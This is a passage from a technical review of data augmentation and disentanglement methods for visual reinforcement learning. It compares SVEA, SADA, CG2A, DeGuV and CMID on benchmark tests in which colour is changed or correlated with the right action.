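Now suppose that the two poles look equally long but differ in weight, and that only colour distinguishes them. Recolouring no longer preserves values. The right behaviour for the same recoloured picture is one half the time and the other half the time, so a policy trained only on recoloured pictures averages 600, whereas one that uses colour would get 900.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, observed this error in a simple game where a block must get past an obstacle. When the obstacle's colour was irrelevant, agents with random convolution solved 50.7% of unseen levels in one set-up, against 17.8% for agents with standard regularisation alone. When the colour determined the right action, agents with random convolution solved 99.6% of the levels with green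 obstacles but 6.2% of those with red ones, apparently because they had learned one behaviour for both colours.

SVEA's unaltered images should give some protection against losing a useful cue, for the same reason that they can preserve a spurious one. The loss does not distinguish a colour that matters from one that only seems to, so whoever chooses the augmentation has to know which colours matter. This can also change with the task. Batra and Sukhatme give the example of a robot that first has to stack a blue cube and later a red one.

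*Don't Touch What Matters (2022)* tries to automate the choice of which image regions to alter. It measures how sensitive the policy's output is to each region, then alters only the less sensitive ones. This protects task-relevant pixels, but it could also protect a correlated cue. If the policy already relies on the pole's colour, the pole is a sensitive region and the method would leave it unaltered. The cue would then remain, because only changing the pole's colour could remove it.

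### Augmentation as weak disentanglement

Batra and Sukhatme propose a disentanglement method that needs no augmentation, but they argue that disentanglement and augmentation have the same goal. In their Theorem 1, they present augmentation as a weak form of disentanglement, in which a single number in the representation may mix several factors, such as length and angle, but never a relevant factor with an irrelevant one.

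The set-up has a list of factors s₁, …, s_n that are statistically independent, and a rendering function that turns them into a picture. Some factors are relevant to the task and the others are not. The encoder turns the picture into numbers z_k, and ŝ_i stands for the approximation of factor s_i that these numbers contain. The theorem says that if the optimal Q-function is immune to changes in the irrelevant factors, then

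cov(ŝ_i, ŝ_j | z_k) = 0

for every relevant s_i, every irrelevant s_j and every z_k. Among pictures that share the same z_k, the encoded length and the encoded colour must not vary together. If z_k were the sum of the two, they would have to: with the sum fixed at 3, a larger length value means a smaller colour value. So either separate numbers hold the two kinds of factor, or the representation omits the irrelevant kind.

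The proof assumes, for contradiction, that colour and length covary within some z_k. Changing the pole's colour then also changes the encoded length, and therefore the Q-value. But because colour is irrelevant, some augmentation produces the same recoloured picture, and the Q-function must give that picture the same value as the original.

The theorem shows less about what augmentation achieves than it seems to, because it assumes immunity and derives a property of the representation from it. Whether training produces that immunity remains an open question. The proof also assumes that every change to an irrelevant factor corresponds to some available augmentation. A 4-pixel shift does not meet this condition for changes in colour.

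The last step of the proof also fails in a simple case. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, length plus colour and length minus colour. Their sum is twice the length, so a critic that uses only the sum is immune to colour, even though both numbers depend on it. The critic's immunity therefore does not guarantee that the encoder represents length and colour in separate numbers, and an actor with the same encoder could still recover the colour from the difference between the two outputs.

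The independence assumption matters most for correlated cues, which violate it by definition. In the example, short red poles make up 45% of training episodes, compared with 25% if length and colour were independent. A perfectly disentangled representation would have one number each for length, colour and angle. Among pictures with the same angle, the length and colour numbers would still be correlated, because length and colour are correlated in the training data. The representation would therefore fail the theorem's condition even though each number encodes only one feature.

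Batra and Sukhatme also draw a practical conclusion. To learn a representation without irrelevant factors, they say, augmentation in effect estimates the distribution of the relevant factors by summing over all values of all the others:

p(relevant) = Σ p(relevant, irrelevant)

They infer that training needs data for every variation of the irrelevant factors, which may be prohibitively expensive to collect in the real world. Ten settings each for colour, background, lighting and camera already make 10,000 combinations. A random sample can estimate a sum without covering every term, so this is less of a problem for recolouring, which takes little compute, than for changes that no image filter can imitate. Summing is also the wrong operation for a correlated cue. Adding up the short poles of both colours gives the right frequency, 45% + 5% = 50%, but leaves colour correlated with length. Removing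 the correlation requires drawing new colours independently of length, as in the intervention that Ilse and colleagues describe.

von Kügelgen and colleagues have a theorem that suits correlated cues better. They divide the factors into content, which the augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change, and they let content influence style. They prove that an encoder recovers all of the content and none of the style if it gives both copies of a picture the same representation while keeping the representations of different pictures spread out. The theorem requires every style factor to have some chance of changing and every combination of values to be possible. It separates content from style as blocks, without separating the factors inside each block. It also concerns a different training objective, so it does not vouch for SVEA, whose loss compares only values.

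In their simulations, the representation predicted style with a score of at most 0.07 when all the factors were independent of one another. The score rose to 0.37 when the content factors depended on one another and the style factors did too. It reached 0.80 when content also influenced style, although the content score was still 0.99. The last rise probably occurred because style can be guessed from content, so a high style score may not mean that a trained encoder has kept style itself. Similarly, if an encoder held only the pole's length, an observer could still use it to guess the pole's colour correctly 90% of the time.

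### When augmentation should be enough

Taken together, these arguments imply that augmentation should remove a correlated cue if five conditions hold.

1. The cue is irrelevant, so that changing it leaves the value of every action as it was.
2. The alteration changes the cue independently of the feature that matters, and no substitute survives, such as a match with the sky. Ilse and colleagues warn that an augmentation may reach only some of the spurious features, and that there is usually no way to verify that it reaches them all. A cue in the shape of a body is out of reach for any recolouring.
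3. The random changes cover the values that the agent will meet at test.
4. The feature that matters survives the alteration, and the encoder can learn to read it. This is harder to arrange than it seems. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed hues inside the renderer, their encoder still identified the type of object perfectly (a score of 1.00), but when they distorted the colours of the finished picture, the score fell to 0.42.
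5. The invariance reaches the actor, either because the shared encoder has really discarded the cue or because the actor's own training penalises using it.

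## Benchmark tests on changed colours, backgrounds and camera positions

SVEA does not ensure the last of these conditions, because its actor never trains on a strongly altered image. Hansen, who had led the work on SVEA, addressed this problem in 2024 with Almuzairee and Christensen in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SADA (Stabilized Actor-Critic under Data Augmentation), trains the actor on altered images too. They tested it on rotated and shifted scenes as well as recoloured ones, because most earlier benchmarks had changed only colours and backgrounds.

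### Two objections to SVEA

The main objection is that a convolutional encoder can learn to give a red pole and a green pole the same output, but has no similar way to cancel a shift or a rotation. The encoder applies the same small filters to every part of a picture. If the cart and pole appear ten pixels further right, the filters produce the same responses, but further right in the encoder's output. The next layer of the actor has a separate weight for each position, so it receives unfamiliar input. Averaging the responses over the whole picture would cancel the shift, but the agent would then lose the position of the cart. Rotation is harder to handle than a shift because it also turns the edges that the filters detect.

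The other objection applies to colour as well: the critic's own layers may absorb part of the robustness, which then never reaches the actor.

Almuzairee and colleagues measured how much trained agents' actions varied with changes to the input. The SVEA agent's actions varied more under rotations and shifts than under photometric changes, although it had trained with all of them.

### How SADA trains the actor

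SADA keeps SVEA's critic update and changes the actor's. One update runs as follows, again with invented values.

1. The algorithm draws 256 steps from the replay buffer and makes a strongly altered copy, s_aug, of each current image s.
2. It updates the critic as SVEA does.
3. The actor chooses an action for each of the two images. Suppose it pushes with 0.7 when it sees s and with −0.2 when it sees s_aug, which is the same scene rotated.
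4. The critic evaluates both actions from the unaltered image. It gives 50 to the push of 0.7 and 44 to the push of −0.2.
5. The actor's weights change so as to raise the average of these values, which is now 47.

Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, the actor's loss is

L = −½ · [Q(s, π(s)) + Q(s, π(s_aug))]

where π(s) is the action that the actor chooses for s. The actor can lower this loss by choosing an action for the rotated image that is as good as its action for the original. The critic always judges from the unaltered image because its estimates are more reliable there. If it judged the second action from the rotated image, its errors about rotated images would also mislead the actor.

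### Six augmentations and twelve tests

For each altered image, SADA picks one of six augmentations at random. Almuzairee and colleagues also extended the DMControl Generalization Benchmark into DMC-GB2, which has six kinds of test, each in an easy and a hard version.

| Augmentation in training | Corresponding tests in DMC-GB2 |
|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 180 degrees | Rotated scenes |
| Shift by up to 16 pixels | Shifted scenes |
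| Rotation, then shift | Rotated and shifted scenes |
| Random convolution | Random colours |
| Random overlay | Video backgrounds |
| Random convolution, then overlay | Random colours with video backgrounds |

A large rotation turns the whole picture, including the floor, so the agent can presumably work out which way is up. If so, the rotation satisfies the rule that an alteration must preserve values. In the harder rotation test on cart-pole, SADA averaged 746 and SVEA 219.

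The main experiment compared four methods on six Control Suite tasks, with five runs of a million steps each. DrQ used only its usual small shifts. "Naive DrQ" applied the strong augmentations to every image, including those used to compute the Q-target. In a further experiment, the agents trained with either the three geometric augmentations or the three photometric ones. The table gives mean returns over all six tasks and the six tests of each kind. The figures for the further experiment are averages of the published scores for each task.

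| Method | Geometric tests, geometric training | Geometric tests, all six augmentations | Photometric tests, photometric training | Photometric tests, all six augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, no strong augmentation | 184 | 184 | 322 | 322 |
| Naive DrQ | 456 | 217 | 642 | 246 |
| SVEA | 331 | 232 | 668 | 527 |
| SADA | 705 | 690 | 752 | 658 |

The geometric results support the objection about the encoder. When the agents trained with geometric augmentations alone, naive DrQ scored 456 and SVEA scored 331, even though SVEA was designed to train more stably. Naive DrQ did better because its actor had trained on rotated and shifted images, while SVEA's had not. SADA also trains its actor on these images but avoids naive DrQ's unstable targets, and it scored 705.

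The objection about colour matters less because SADA's lead over SVEA is 84 points with photometric training, compared with 374 with geometric training. Part of the 84-point lead may be due to chance. SVEA averaged 813 on the standing task with heavy colour changes, but with a standard deviation of 343, which is about what one failed run in five would produce. SADA's scores also varied widely on one task. After geometric training, it averaged 728 on the walking task with mild rotation, with a standard deviation of 369.

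The ablations show that the actor and the critic contribute different kinds of robustness. All of these agents trained with all six augmentations.

| Variant of SADA | Geometric tests | Photometric tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 690 | 658 |
| No strong augmentation in the critic's update | 655 | 432 |
| All images altered in the actor's update | 410 | 581 |
| All images altered in the critic's update | 358 | 312 |

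Without strong augmentation in the critic's update, SADA loses only 35 points on geometric tests but 226 on photometric ones. This fits the network design, in which only the critic's loss trains the encoder, so the encoder learns to discard colour only if the critic sees recoloured images. The actor can learn to handle rotated features by itself. Altering every image in the critic's update lowers performance the most, but this variant removes both the unaltered images and the clean Q-target, so it is unclear which removal matters more.

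Almuzairee and colleagues also found that SADA beat the other methods on the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera moves. This result is useful because rotating or shifting a flat image does not reproduce the change in perspective that a moving camera causes.

### Why more augmentations can make an agent worse

On the photometric tests, every method scored lower after training with all six augmentations than after training with only the three photometric ones. SADA's score fell by 94 points, SVEA's by 141 and naive DrQ's by 396. One likely reason is that only half of the altered images in the broader training were photometric.

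Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) identified another cause in *Improving Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Conflict-aware Gradient Agreement Augmentation*. They altered the images given to an SVEA-type agent by small shifts, random convolution, cutout and MixUp (which blends two images), and compared the gradients that training computed for each augmentation. A gradient is a list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction to adjust each weight in the network.

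The gradients differed greatly in size, so one or two augmentations could dominate the update. Many pairs also conflicted, meaning that the angle between them was more than 90 degrees. Suppose a network has only two weights, and that random convolution gives the gradient (3, 1) while overlay gives (−1, 2). The gradients have the same sign for the second weight but opposite signs for the first. Their average is (1, 1.5), so the first weight changes in the direction given by random convolution, and the error on overlaid images may grow.

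Their remedy, CG2A, has two parts. The first gives each gradient g_i a weight that depends on how well it agrees with all the gradients together:

w_i = (Σ_j g_i · g_j) / (Σ_k |Σ_j g_k · g_j|)

In the example, this gives random convolution a weight of 9/13 and overlay a weight of 4/13. The weight increases with both agreement and gradient size, so the formula does not guarantee that a dominant gradient will shrink. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the dominant gradients shrank in practice.

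The other part, soft gradient surgery, handles each network weight separately. If all the gradients have the same sign for that weight, they stay unchanged. If the signs differ, the algorithm multiplies those entries by a random factor between 0.22 and 0.28. With a factor of 0.25, the example gradients become (0.75, 1) and (−0.25, 2), and their plain average becomes (0.25, 1.5). The update now mostly changes the weight on which both augmentations agree. Deleting the conflicting entries worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to lost information.

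They tested the parts on four tasks with the harder video backgrounds, using random convolution, overlay and a fainter overlay:

| Training | Mean return over four tasks |
|---|---|
| SAC with small shifts only | 149 |
| Three augmentations, simply combined | 431 |
| With agreement weights | 520 |
| With soft gradient surgery | 726 |
| With both | 802 |

SVEA averages 468 on the same tasks with a single augmentation, so simply combining three augmentations was no better than using one. Most of the improvement came from gradient surgery. Gradient conflict is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the harm, although Liu and colleagues, unlike SADA, did not combine rotations with colour changes.

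The full CG2A method beat SVEA on all 18 combinations of task and test set. Its mean return over six tasks was 834 with random colours, compared with 776 for SVEA, and 641 with the harder videos, compared with 395. CG2A also did much better on a simulated robot task, inserting a peg into a box under new lighting and textures. SVEA's return fell from 178 in the training scene to between −21 and 97 in three test scenes, while CG2A's fell from 190 to between 155 and 174.

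### Masking the picture with a depth camera

Another approach is to hide irrelevant parts of the image from the agent. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) added a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in the scene. A small network turns the depth image into a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the colour image by the mask blacks out the pixels with values near 0, which should be the irrelevant ones. New colours and textures barely affect the depth image, so they should barely affect the mask.

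The masking network learns from the critic's error. The critic trains on masked images and strongly altered copies of them, as in SVEA. An auxiliary objective encourages the encoder to represent both versions the same way.

Pham and colleagues trained agents on four simulated robot-arm tasks and tested them at three levels of visual change. DeGuV averaged 311 over all tasks and scenes, including the training scene. SVEA averaged 196, and MaDi, which learns its mask from the colour image, averaged 200. How much of the training performance survived is more informative:

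| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 83% | 23% | 24% |
| MaDi | 80% | 32% | 25% |
| DeGuV | 87% | 80% | 80% |

In a task where two arms fit a peg into a hole, SVEA scored higher than DeGuV in the training scene (423 against 381), but in the hard test SVEA fell to 123 while DeGuV still scored 372.

The comparison is not quite even, because the other methods work from colour images, while DeGuV has an extra sensor whose readings the test changes barely affect. Each method also had only three runs. Pham and colleagues did not test the mask without the auxiliary objective, so the mask's share of the gain is unknown.

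In one lifting example, the mask left about 16% of the picture visible, mainly the gripper and the cube. The mask removes misleading background details but keeps the colours of the gripper and cube, so if the cube's colour were a correlated cue, it would remain visible.

### Coverage or extrapolation

Each of SADA's six augmentations has a counterpart among the tests. Batra and Sukhatme's objection about random convolution therefore applies to the whole benchmark. An agent may score well only because its training images covered the test changes, so a high score is weak evidence that it can extrapolate to kinds of change it has never seen. Later work, including the 2026 method from Wang and colleagues, has mostly kept this design.

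The training augmentations do not exactly match the tests. The tests recolour the floor, background and body separately, while random convolution applies a single filter to the whole image. The harder videos replace the background, which overlay leaves half visible. After photometric training, SADA averaged 848 with mild colour changes, 846 with heavy ones, 822 with the easier videos and 512 with the harder ones, where the mismatch is largest. Heavier colour changes barely lowered its score, probably because random convolution had already covered them.

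Two findings from 2026 suggest that coverage is only part of the explanation. *From Observations to Events* (2026) tested an agent called EADream on DMC-GB2 without giving it any altered copies of its images. EADream learns to model its environment and to predict which parts of the picture will change noticeably, which should draw its attention away from a static background. It averaged 750 with heavy colour changes and 477 with the harder videos. SADA averaged 762 and 441 when trained with all six augmentations, but 846 and 512 when trained with only the photometric ones, so an agent trained for these changes still did better.

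Park and colleagues replaced random overlay in their method with random convolution, and then with an augmentation that removes bands of fine detail from the image. They report strong results on three tasks with all three augmentations, and conclude that the choice of augmentation does not drive the robustness. That conclusion goes too far, because overlay still did better than random convolution in the same experiments, and all three augmentations strongly change the picture's appearance without moving the camera. The agents still had trouble when Park and colleagues rotated the camera, a change that none of the three augmentations imitates.

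A clearer test would leave a whole family of changes out of training, for instance by training only with rotations and testing with new colours. The SADA study trained with geometric and photometric changes in separate runs, so it could have included this test, but the published tests evaluate each run only on the family of changes used in its training.

A good reply to the complaint about coverage is that coverage is the purpose of augmentation. Someone who builds a robot for warehouses knows that lighting and floor colours will vary, and can randomise both. If the robot then works in every warehouse, it does not matter whether it extrapolated. Coverage alone also does not guarantee a good score. Naive DrQ and SADA trained with the same six augmentations, yet they averaged 231 and 674 respectively over the twelve tests. The benchmark is therefore a useful measure of how well an algorithm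 can learn a task while its images vary over a known range. The reply holds only where people can foresee the changes and imitate them.

DMC-GB2, like its predecessor, does not test correlated cues. An agent trained in a scene with fixed colours has no reason to learn a colour cue, so testing it on changed colours cannot show that it has dropped one.

The harder videos come closest to testing for a spurious feature, because they remove shadows that an agent may have relied on. But a missing shadow only takes away information, whereas a reversed cue, like colour in the example of the two poles, can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Testing the effect of a reversed cue requires training the agent in a scene where colour usually goes with length, then testing it in one where it usually does not.

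## Experiments where colour is correlated with the right behaviour

In 2023, Dunion and colleagues added a colour correlation to four Control Suite tasks, trained SVEA and four other methods on them, and then reversed or removed the correlation. On cart-pole, SVEA's return after the reversal was 233 out of 1,000, and it rose to 746 when they added their own disentanglement objective, CMID (Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement). It is hard to say how far SVEA's low score counts against strong augmentation in general, partly because the paper does not name the augmentation.

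### Two bodies in two colours

Each task has two versions of the body, A and B, which differ in details such as lengths or joint positions. In cart-pole, the poles have different lengths. The difference is visible and changes the physics, so each body needs its own policy. At the start of an episode, the simulator picks a body with equal probability and then picks its colour. In training, body A is blue with probability 0.95 and otherwise green, and the reverse is true for body B.

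| Body and colour | Training | Reversed test | Uncorrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blue | 47.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| A, green | 2.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| B, blue | 2.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| B, green | 47.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

The agent therefore meets a rare pairing in one training episode out of 20, and both tests are pure correlation shifts.

The tasks are cart-pole swing-up, walking, finger spinning, and making a one-legged hopper stand. Besides SVEA with and without CMID, Dunion and colleagues trained DrQ, which augments images only with small shifts, and CURL, an auxiliary objective that gives two altered copies of an image similar representations. They also trained SVEA-TED, which adds an earlier disentanglement objective that assumes independent factors. They ran each method five times and measured the zero-shot return over ten episodes per run. Training then continued under the new correlation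 to test whether the agents could recover.

### Why independence is the wrong goal

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. Most disentanglement objectives try to reduce the mutual information between the numbers in the representation to zero. In these training scenes, however, colour provides 0.71 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the body. A representation with one number for the body and another for the colour would be ideal, but such an objective would penalise it.

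Such an objective can even favour a worse representation. Suppose one number holds the colour and another holds whether the body has its usual colour. These numbers are independent, because 95% of blue bodies and 95% of green bodies have their usual colour. But no single number identifies the body, and an actor that uses only the colour number still picks the right behaviour in 95% of training episodes.

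Träuble and colleagues studied this problem in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021). According to Dunion and colleagues, the study analysed methods based on variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, and found that the representations encoded the correlations. Träuble's group proposed weak supervision during training or a later correction with labelled data, but an agent that explores on its own has no such labels. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced TED, acknowledges that guarantees of disentanglement usually assume independent factors and do not extend to correlated ones.

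### What CMID requires of the representation

CMID has a weaker requirement. Two numbers may be correlated overall, provided that neither adds information about the other for someone who already knows certain facts about the recent past. Conditional mutual information measures what is added:

I(X; Y | Z) = average of log [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ]

This is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. For each number z_n in the representation, CMID tries to minimise

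I( z_n(t) ; z_rest(t) | z_n(t−1), a(t−1) )

where z_rest stands for all the other numbers, z_n(t−1) is the same number one step earlier, and a(t−1) is the last action. A blue pole normally suggests body A. But the pole's length does not change during an episode, so if the previous frame already gave the length, the colour adds nothing. Separate numbers for length and colour therefore meet the requirement, however strongly the two are correlated.

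The last action belongs in the condition because it links the factors. For example, a push changes both the cart's position and the pole's angle. But conditioning on the action alone would create a new link. Suppose the agent pushes hard only if the pole is long or the cart is off-centre. A hard push with a short pole then implies that the cart was off-centre, even if length and position are otherwise unrelated. Conditioning on the previous value of z_n as well removes that link.

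In theory, the condition should include every earlier step of the episode. Dunion and colleagues use only the most recent one, because the full history would be too large to learn from. When they tried two or three steps on cart-pole, the agents took longer to reach good performance.

### One CMID update

The encoder outputs 56 numbers in these experiments. After SVEA's ordinary update, CMID works on the same batch of 128 steps.

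1. The encoder processes the current images, and a slowly updated copy of it processes the previous ones. CMID uses the same augmentations as SVEA.
2. For one of the numbers, say the seventh, the algorithm compares the previous seventh number and the last action across the batch. For each step, it finds the five others that match most closely.
3. It makes a shuffled sample by keeping the seventh number and taking the other 55 from one of those neighbours.
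4. It repeats this for all 56 numbers.
5. A separate network, the discriminator, trains to distinguish real samples from shuffled ones. Its output d is the estimated probability that a sample is real.
6. The encoder then trains to make real samples look shuffled to the discriminator.

If the seventh number depends on the others in a way that the condition does not explain, shuffling breaks the dependence and the discriminator can detect the difference. When the best possible discriminator can only guess, the conditional mutual information is zero. Written in the usual form for such losses, and averaged over the 56 numbers, the two objectives are:

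- Discriminator: L_D = −log d(real) − log(1 − d(shuffled))
- Encoder: L_A = −α · log(1 − d(real))

The coefficient α weights the encoder's loss relative to the reinforcement learning loss. It is 0.5 on cart-pole and 0.1 on the other tasks. With α at 0.5, the encoder's loss is 1.15 if the discriminator assigns a real sample a 90% probability of being real, and 0.35 if it assigns 50%.

CMID also changes how the agent represents motion. SVEA's encoder can extract velocity from stacked frames, but velocity directly causes changes in position, so velocity and position would not be independent given the condition. SVEA-CMID therefore encodes each frame separately and stacks the three representations. It thus differs from SVEA in more than the auxiliary objective, and the comparison includes no plain SVEA agent with separately encoded frames. The objective does seem to matter, since lowering α reduced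 the return both in training and after the reversal.

### What the objective can miss or remove

A disentangled representation must meet the requirement, but the formula shows that an entangled one can meet it too. Body and colour both stay fixed during an episode, so any number computed only from them is fixed too. Its previous value determines it, and other numbers add no information. "Length plus colour" therefore meets the requirement just as length alone does.

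The objective discourages some mixtures of fixed factors with moving ones, such as colour with pole angle, and that may make the pole's length easier to learn. But it does not directly separate length from colour, and Dunion and colleagues do not discuss this gap. The support for CMID therefore comes more from its results than from its derivation.

Conditional objectives can also remove too much, a risk that *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) examines in image classification. In one test, the images show coloured digits, classed as odd or even. Two odd digits, 3 and 9, have opposite colour splits, 90% to 10% and 10% to 90%, so any feature that separates them also predicts colour within the odd class. An objective that removes all colour information given "odd" must therefore remove the features that distinguish 3 from 9.

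CMID conditions on the recent past instead of a class label, so the example does not apply to it directly. But CMID could lose useful information in the same way if two factors remained linked through something older than the previous step.

### Returns after the correlation changes

The tables give the mean zero-shot return and its standard error over five runs. The standard deviation between runs is about 2.2 times the standard error.

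With the correlation reversed:

| Method | Cart-pole, swing up | Walker, walk | Finger, spin | Hopper, stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA-CMID | 746 ± 78 | 794 ± 36 | 940 ± 19 | 826 ± 16 |
| SVEA | 233 ± 25 | 461 ± 51 | 634 ± 123 | 686 ± 171 |
| SVEA-TED | 577 ± 152 | 543 ± 115 | 755 ± 76 | 624 ± 167 |
| CURL | 262 ± 35 | 286 ± 54 | 386 ± 142 | 306 ± 160 |
| DrQ | 201 ± 21 | 417 ± 32 | 843 ± 49 | 532 ± 183 |

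With colour and body uncorrelated:

| Method | Cart-pole, swing up | Walker, walk | Finger, spin | Hopper, stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA-CMID | 879 ± 12 | 815 ± 30 | 953 ± 16 | 816 ± 37 |
| SVEA | 372 ± 21 | 652 ± 34 | 680 ± 98 | 527 ± 182 |
| SVEA-TED | 667 ± 121 | 561 ± 69 | 821 ± 60 | 643 ± 171 |
| CURL | 524 ± 84 | 606 ± 51 | 562 ± 120 | 343 ± 151 |
| DrQ | 522 ± 55 | 653 ± 26 | 872 ± 30 | 532 ± 150 |

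SVEA-CMID has the highest mean in all eight columns. Its lead over SVEA is at least 3.5 times its own standard error on cart-pole and walking, and about 2.5 times on finger spinning. On the hopper, the lead is only 0.8 times its standard error in the reversed test and 1.6 times in the uncorrelated test, so chance could explain it. The hopper scores are so noisy that SVEA did better with the correlation reversed than with no correlation, although the reversed test should be harder for an agent that uses colour.

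Dunion and colleagues report that CMID raised SVEA's returns by 77% on average. That figure matches the mean of the eight percentage gains in the tables, which range from 20% to 220%. The two largest gains, 220% and 137%, are both on cart-pole. Without them, the mean is 43%. The median of all eight is about 52%. These are still large improvements, but 77% is a poor guide to what CMID would add on a new task.

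TED did better than its independence assumption would suggest. Dunion and colleagues included it to show that methods with this assumption fail under strong correlations, yet SVEA-TED beat SVEA in six of the eight columns. On cart-pole with the correlation reversed, SVEA-TED's mean of 577 was below SVEA-CMID's by only about one standard error of the difference. TED can therefore help, but its results vary too widely between runs to be reliable.

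When training continued under the new correlation, some of the other methods eventually matched SVEA-CMID, but others never recovered a good policy. The correlation also did harm before the switch, when SVEA-CMID had higher training returns than SVEA on every task. Dunion and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning two policies without using colour to choose between them.

### Whether strong augmentation helped

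DrQ uses only weak augmentation, so comparing it with SVEA gives some indication of what strong augmentation contributes. In the uncorrelated test, DrQ scores higher than SVEA on all four tasks, by 150 points on cart-pole and 192 on finger spinning, but by only 5 on the hopper and 0.1 on walking. The cart-pole lead is 2.5 times its standard error and the finger-spinning lead is 1.9 times. With five runs each, this is only moderate evidence that DrQ was better.

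In the reversed test, SVEA has a higher mean than DrQ on three of the four tasks, but never by more than about one standard error. Averaged over all four, SVEA scores 504 and DrQ 498. Strong augmentation gave no detectable protection against the reversed cue, although the noise could hide a moderate benefit.

The two tests also allow a rough estimate of how each agent did with the usual and the rare pairings. If U is its average return with the usual pairings and R its average with the rare ones, then

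reversed return = 0.95 · R + 0.05 · U

uncorrelated return = 0.5 · R + 0.5 · U

Solving these equations gives:

| Task and method | Usual pairings (U) | Rare pairings (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, DrQ | 878 | 166 |
| Cart-pole, SVEA | 525 | 218 |
| Walker, DrQ | 914 | 391 |
| Walker, SVEA | 865 | 440 |

These estimates could easily be off by 100 points. The same calculation gives SVEA-CMID 1,026 for the usual cart-pole pairings, more than the maximum possible return. Still, the estimates agree with Dunion and colleagues' tests of cart-pole agents on each combination of body and colour. SVEA fell short of a good policy on all four combinations and did worst on the two rare ones.

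On cart-pole, the performance gap between usual and rare pairings is much smaller for SVEA than for DrQ, but mainly because SVEA did worse on the usual ones. Strong augmentation may have made colour less useful to the critic before the critic had learned to measure the pole. SVEA may also have trained poorly for another reason, such as its smaller encoder, which had only 4 convolutional layers compared with 11 in the original SVEA experiments. However, SVEA-CMID performed well with 4 layers.

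The walking task gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. SVEA did almost as well as DrQ on the usual pairings, so it had largely learned the task, but its estimated return fell by about half on the rare pairings.

The relevance of this to strong augmentation depends on which augmentation Dunion and colleagues used. Their paper refers only to "augmented" images, and its list of training settings includes SVEA's loss weights and the 4-pixel padding but no strong augmentation. The TED paper doesn't name one either. Nor does the description of the public code, uoe-agents' *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement*, which traces the SVEA implementation to the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. That benchmark's creators used both random convolution and random overlay, so the code's origin doesn't show which augmentation was used.

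If SVEA's augmentation was random convolution, the altered images largely broke the link between colour and body. Even with perfect recolouring, colour would still match body in 72.5% of all the critic's images, so SVEA's failure would support the earlier argument that its loss can preserve such a cue. If the augmentation was random overlay, the colours became fainter but still predicted the body, so the failure would be little evidence about the effect of recolouring.

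The results do not rule out augmentation as a remedy in either case, because the experiment did not include a method like SADA, which also trains the actor on altered images, or an agent whose body the simulator recolours independently in every episode.

### Stronger correlations, greyscale and unseen colours

Dunion and colleagues ran their further tests on cart-pole. The stronger they made the correlation, the lower SVEA's return was after the reversal. SVEA-CMID held up well until the correlation reached 0.99, where only one training episode in 100 has a rare pairing. Its return then dropped but stayed well above SVEA's.

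Converting every image to greyscale produced the same pattern of results. Greyscale does not remove the cue entirely, because blue and green usually differ in brightness. A common conversion formula gives green about five times the weight of blue. The test is therefore evidence that the effect does not depend on hue, but weaker evidence that the agents can fail without any colour cue.

Another test kept the two bodies but gave them 216 colours spaced evenly over the red, green and blue channels. The agents had trained with the correlation in place and received no further training.

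| Return on unseen colours | SVEA | SVEA-CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Worst colour | 166 ± 14 | 379 ± 70 |
| Best colour | 589 ± 87 | 834 ± 106 |
| Average | 220 ± 27 | 692 ± 166 |

SVEA averaged 220, whereas in the original SVEA paper it scored over 830 on cart-pole in heavily recoloured scenes. The comparison is loose, because the agents in that paper had a single body to control, a larger encoder and no colour cue in training. It still suggests that SVEA's robustness to new colours depends on colour being uninformative in training. Adding CMID did not make the agent ignore colour either. SVEA-CMID's mean score was more than twice as high on its best colour as on its worst, whereas an agent that ignored colour would score about the same on every colour.

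### Which parts of CMID matter

Minimising ordinary instead of conditional mutual information lowered the return both in training and after the reversal. This supports the argument against forcing independence, at least for this kind of objective.

Another variant adapted a supervised method by Funke and colleagues (2022). It conditioned on the true state and used a classifier for each factor. Even with access to the true state, it also did worse than CMID. Dunion and colleagues attribute this to the added complexity of training the classifiers.

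The coefficient α needs tuning. Raising it above 0.5 on cart-pole made a good policy harder to learn, and lowering it hurt generalisation and slowed the learning of rare cases. Without the slowly updated copy of the encoder, CMID still improved on SVEA, but its returns were lower and varied more between runs.

### Saliency maps of the two encoders

We cannot tell from the returns whether CMID separated colour from length. Researchers would normally check this with disentanglement scores, but the existing scores assume independent factors. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group that developed CMID, lists the lack of a metric for correlated data and the lack of an agreed definition as open problems.

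Dunion and colleagues instead made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a chosen number in the representation. They used integrated gradients, which compares the picture with a baseline, here an all-black image, and divides the difference in that number among the pixels. In the trained SVEA encoder, a single number depended on many parts of the scene, whereas some numbers in the SVEA-CMID encoder depended mainly on the pole. Dunion and colleagues interpret those numbers as encoding the pole's length.

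The maps don't establish that interpretation. The pixels along the pole carry both its length and its colour, so a number that encoded only colour could produce a similar map. A more direct test would be to change the pole's colour while holding its length fixed and check which numbers change. The maps do support the weaker claim that CMID's encoder separates different parts of the scene better than SVEA's.

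### Cost and scope

CMID increased run time by 67% on average, because it finds neighbours and makes shuffled samples for every number in the representation. Dunion and colleagues suggest using fewer neighbours or a smaller representation where time matters.

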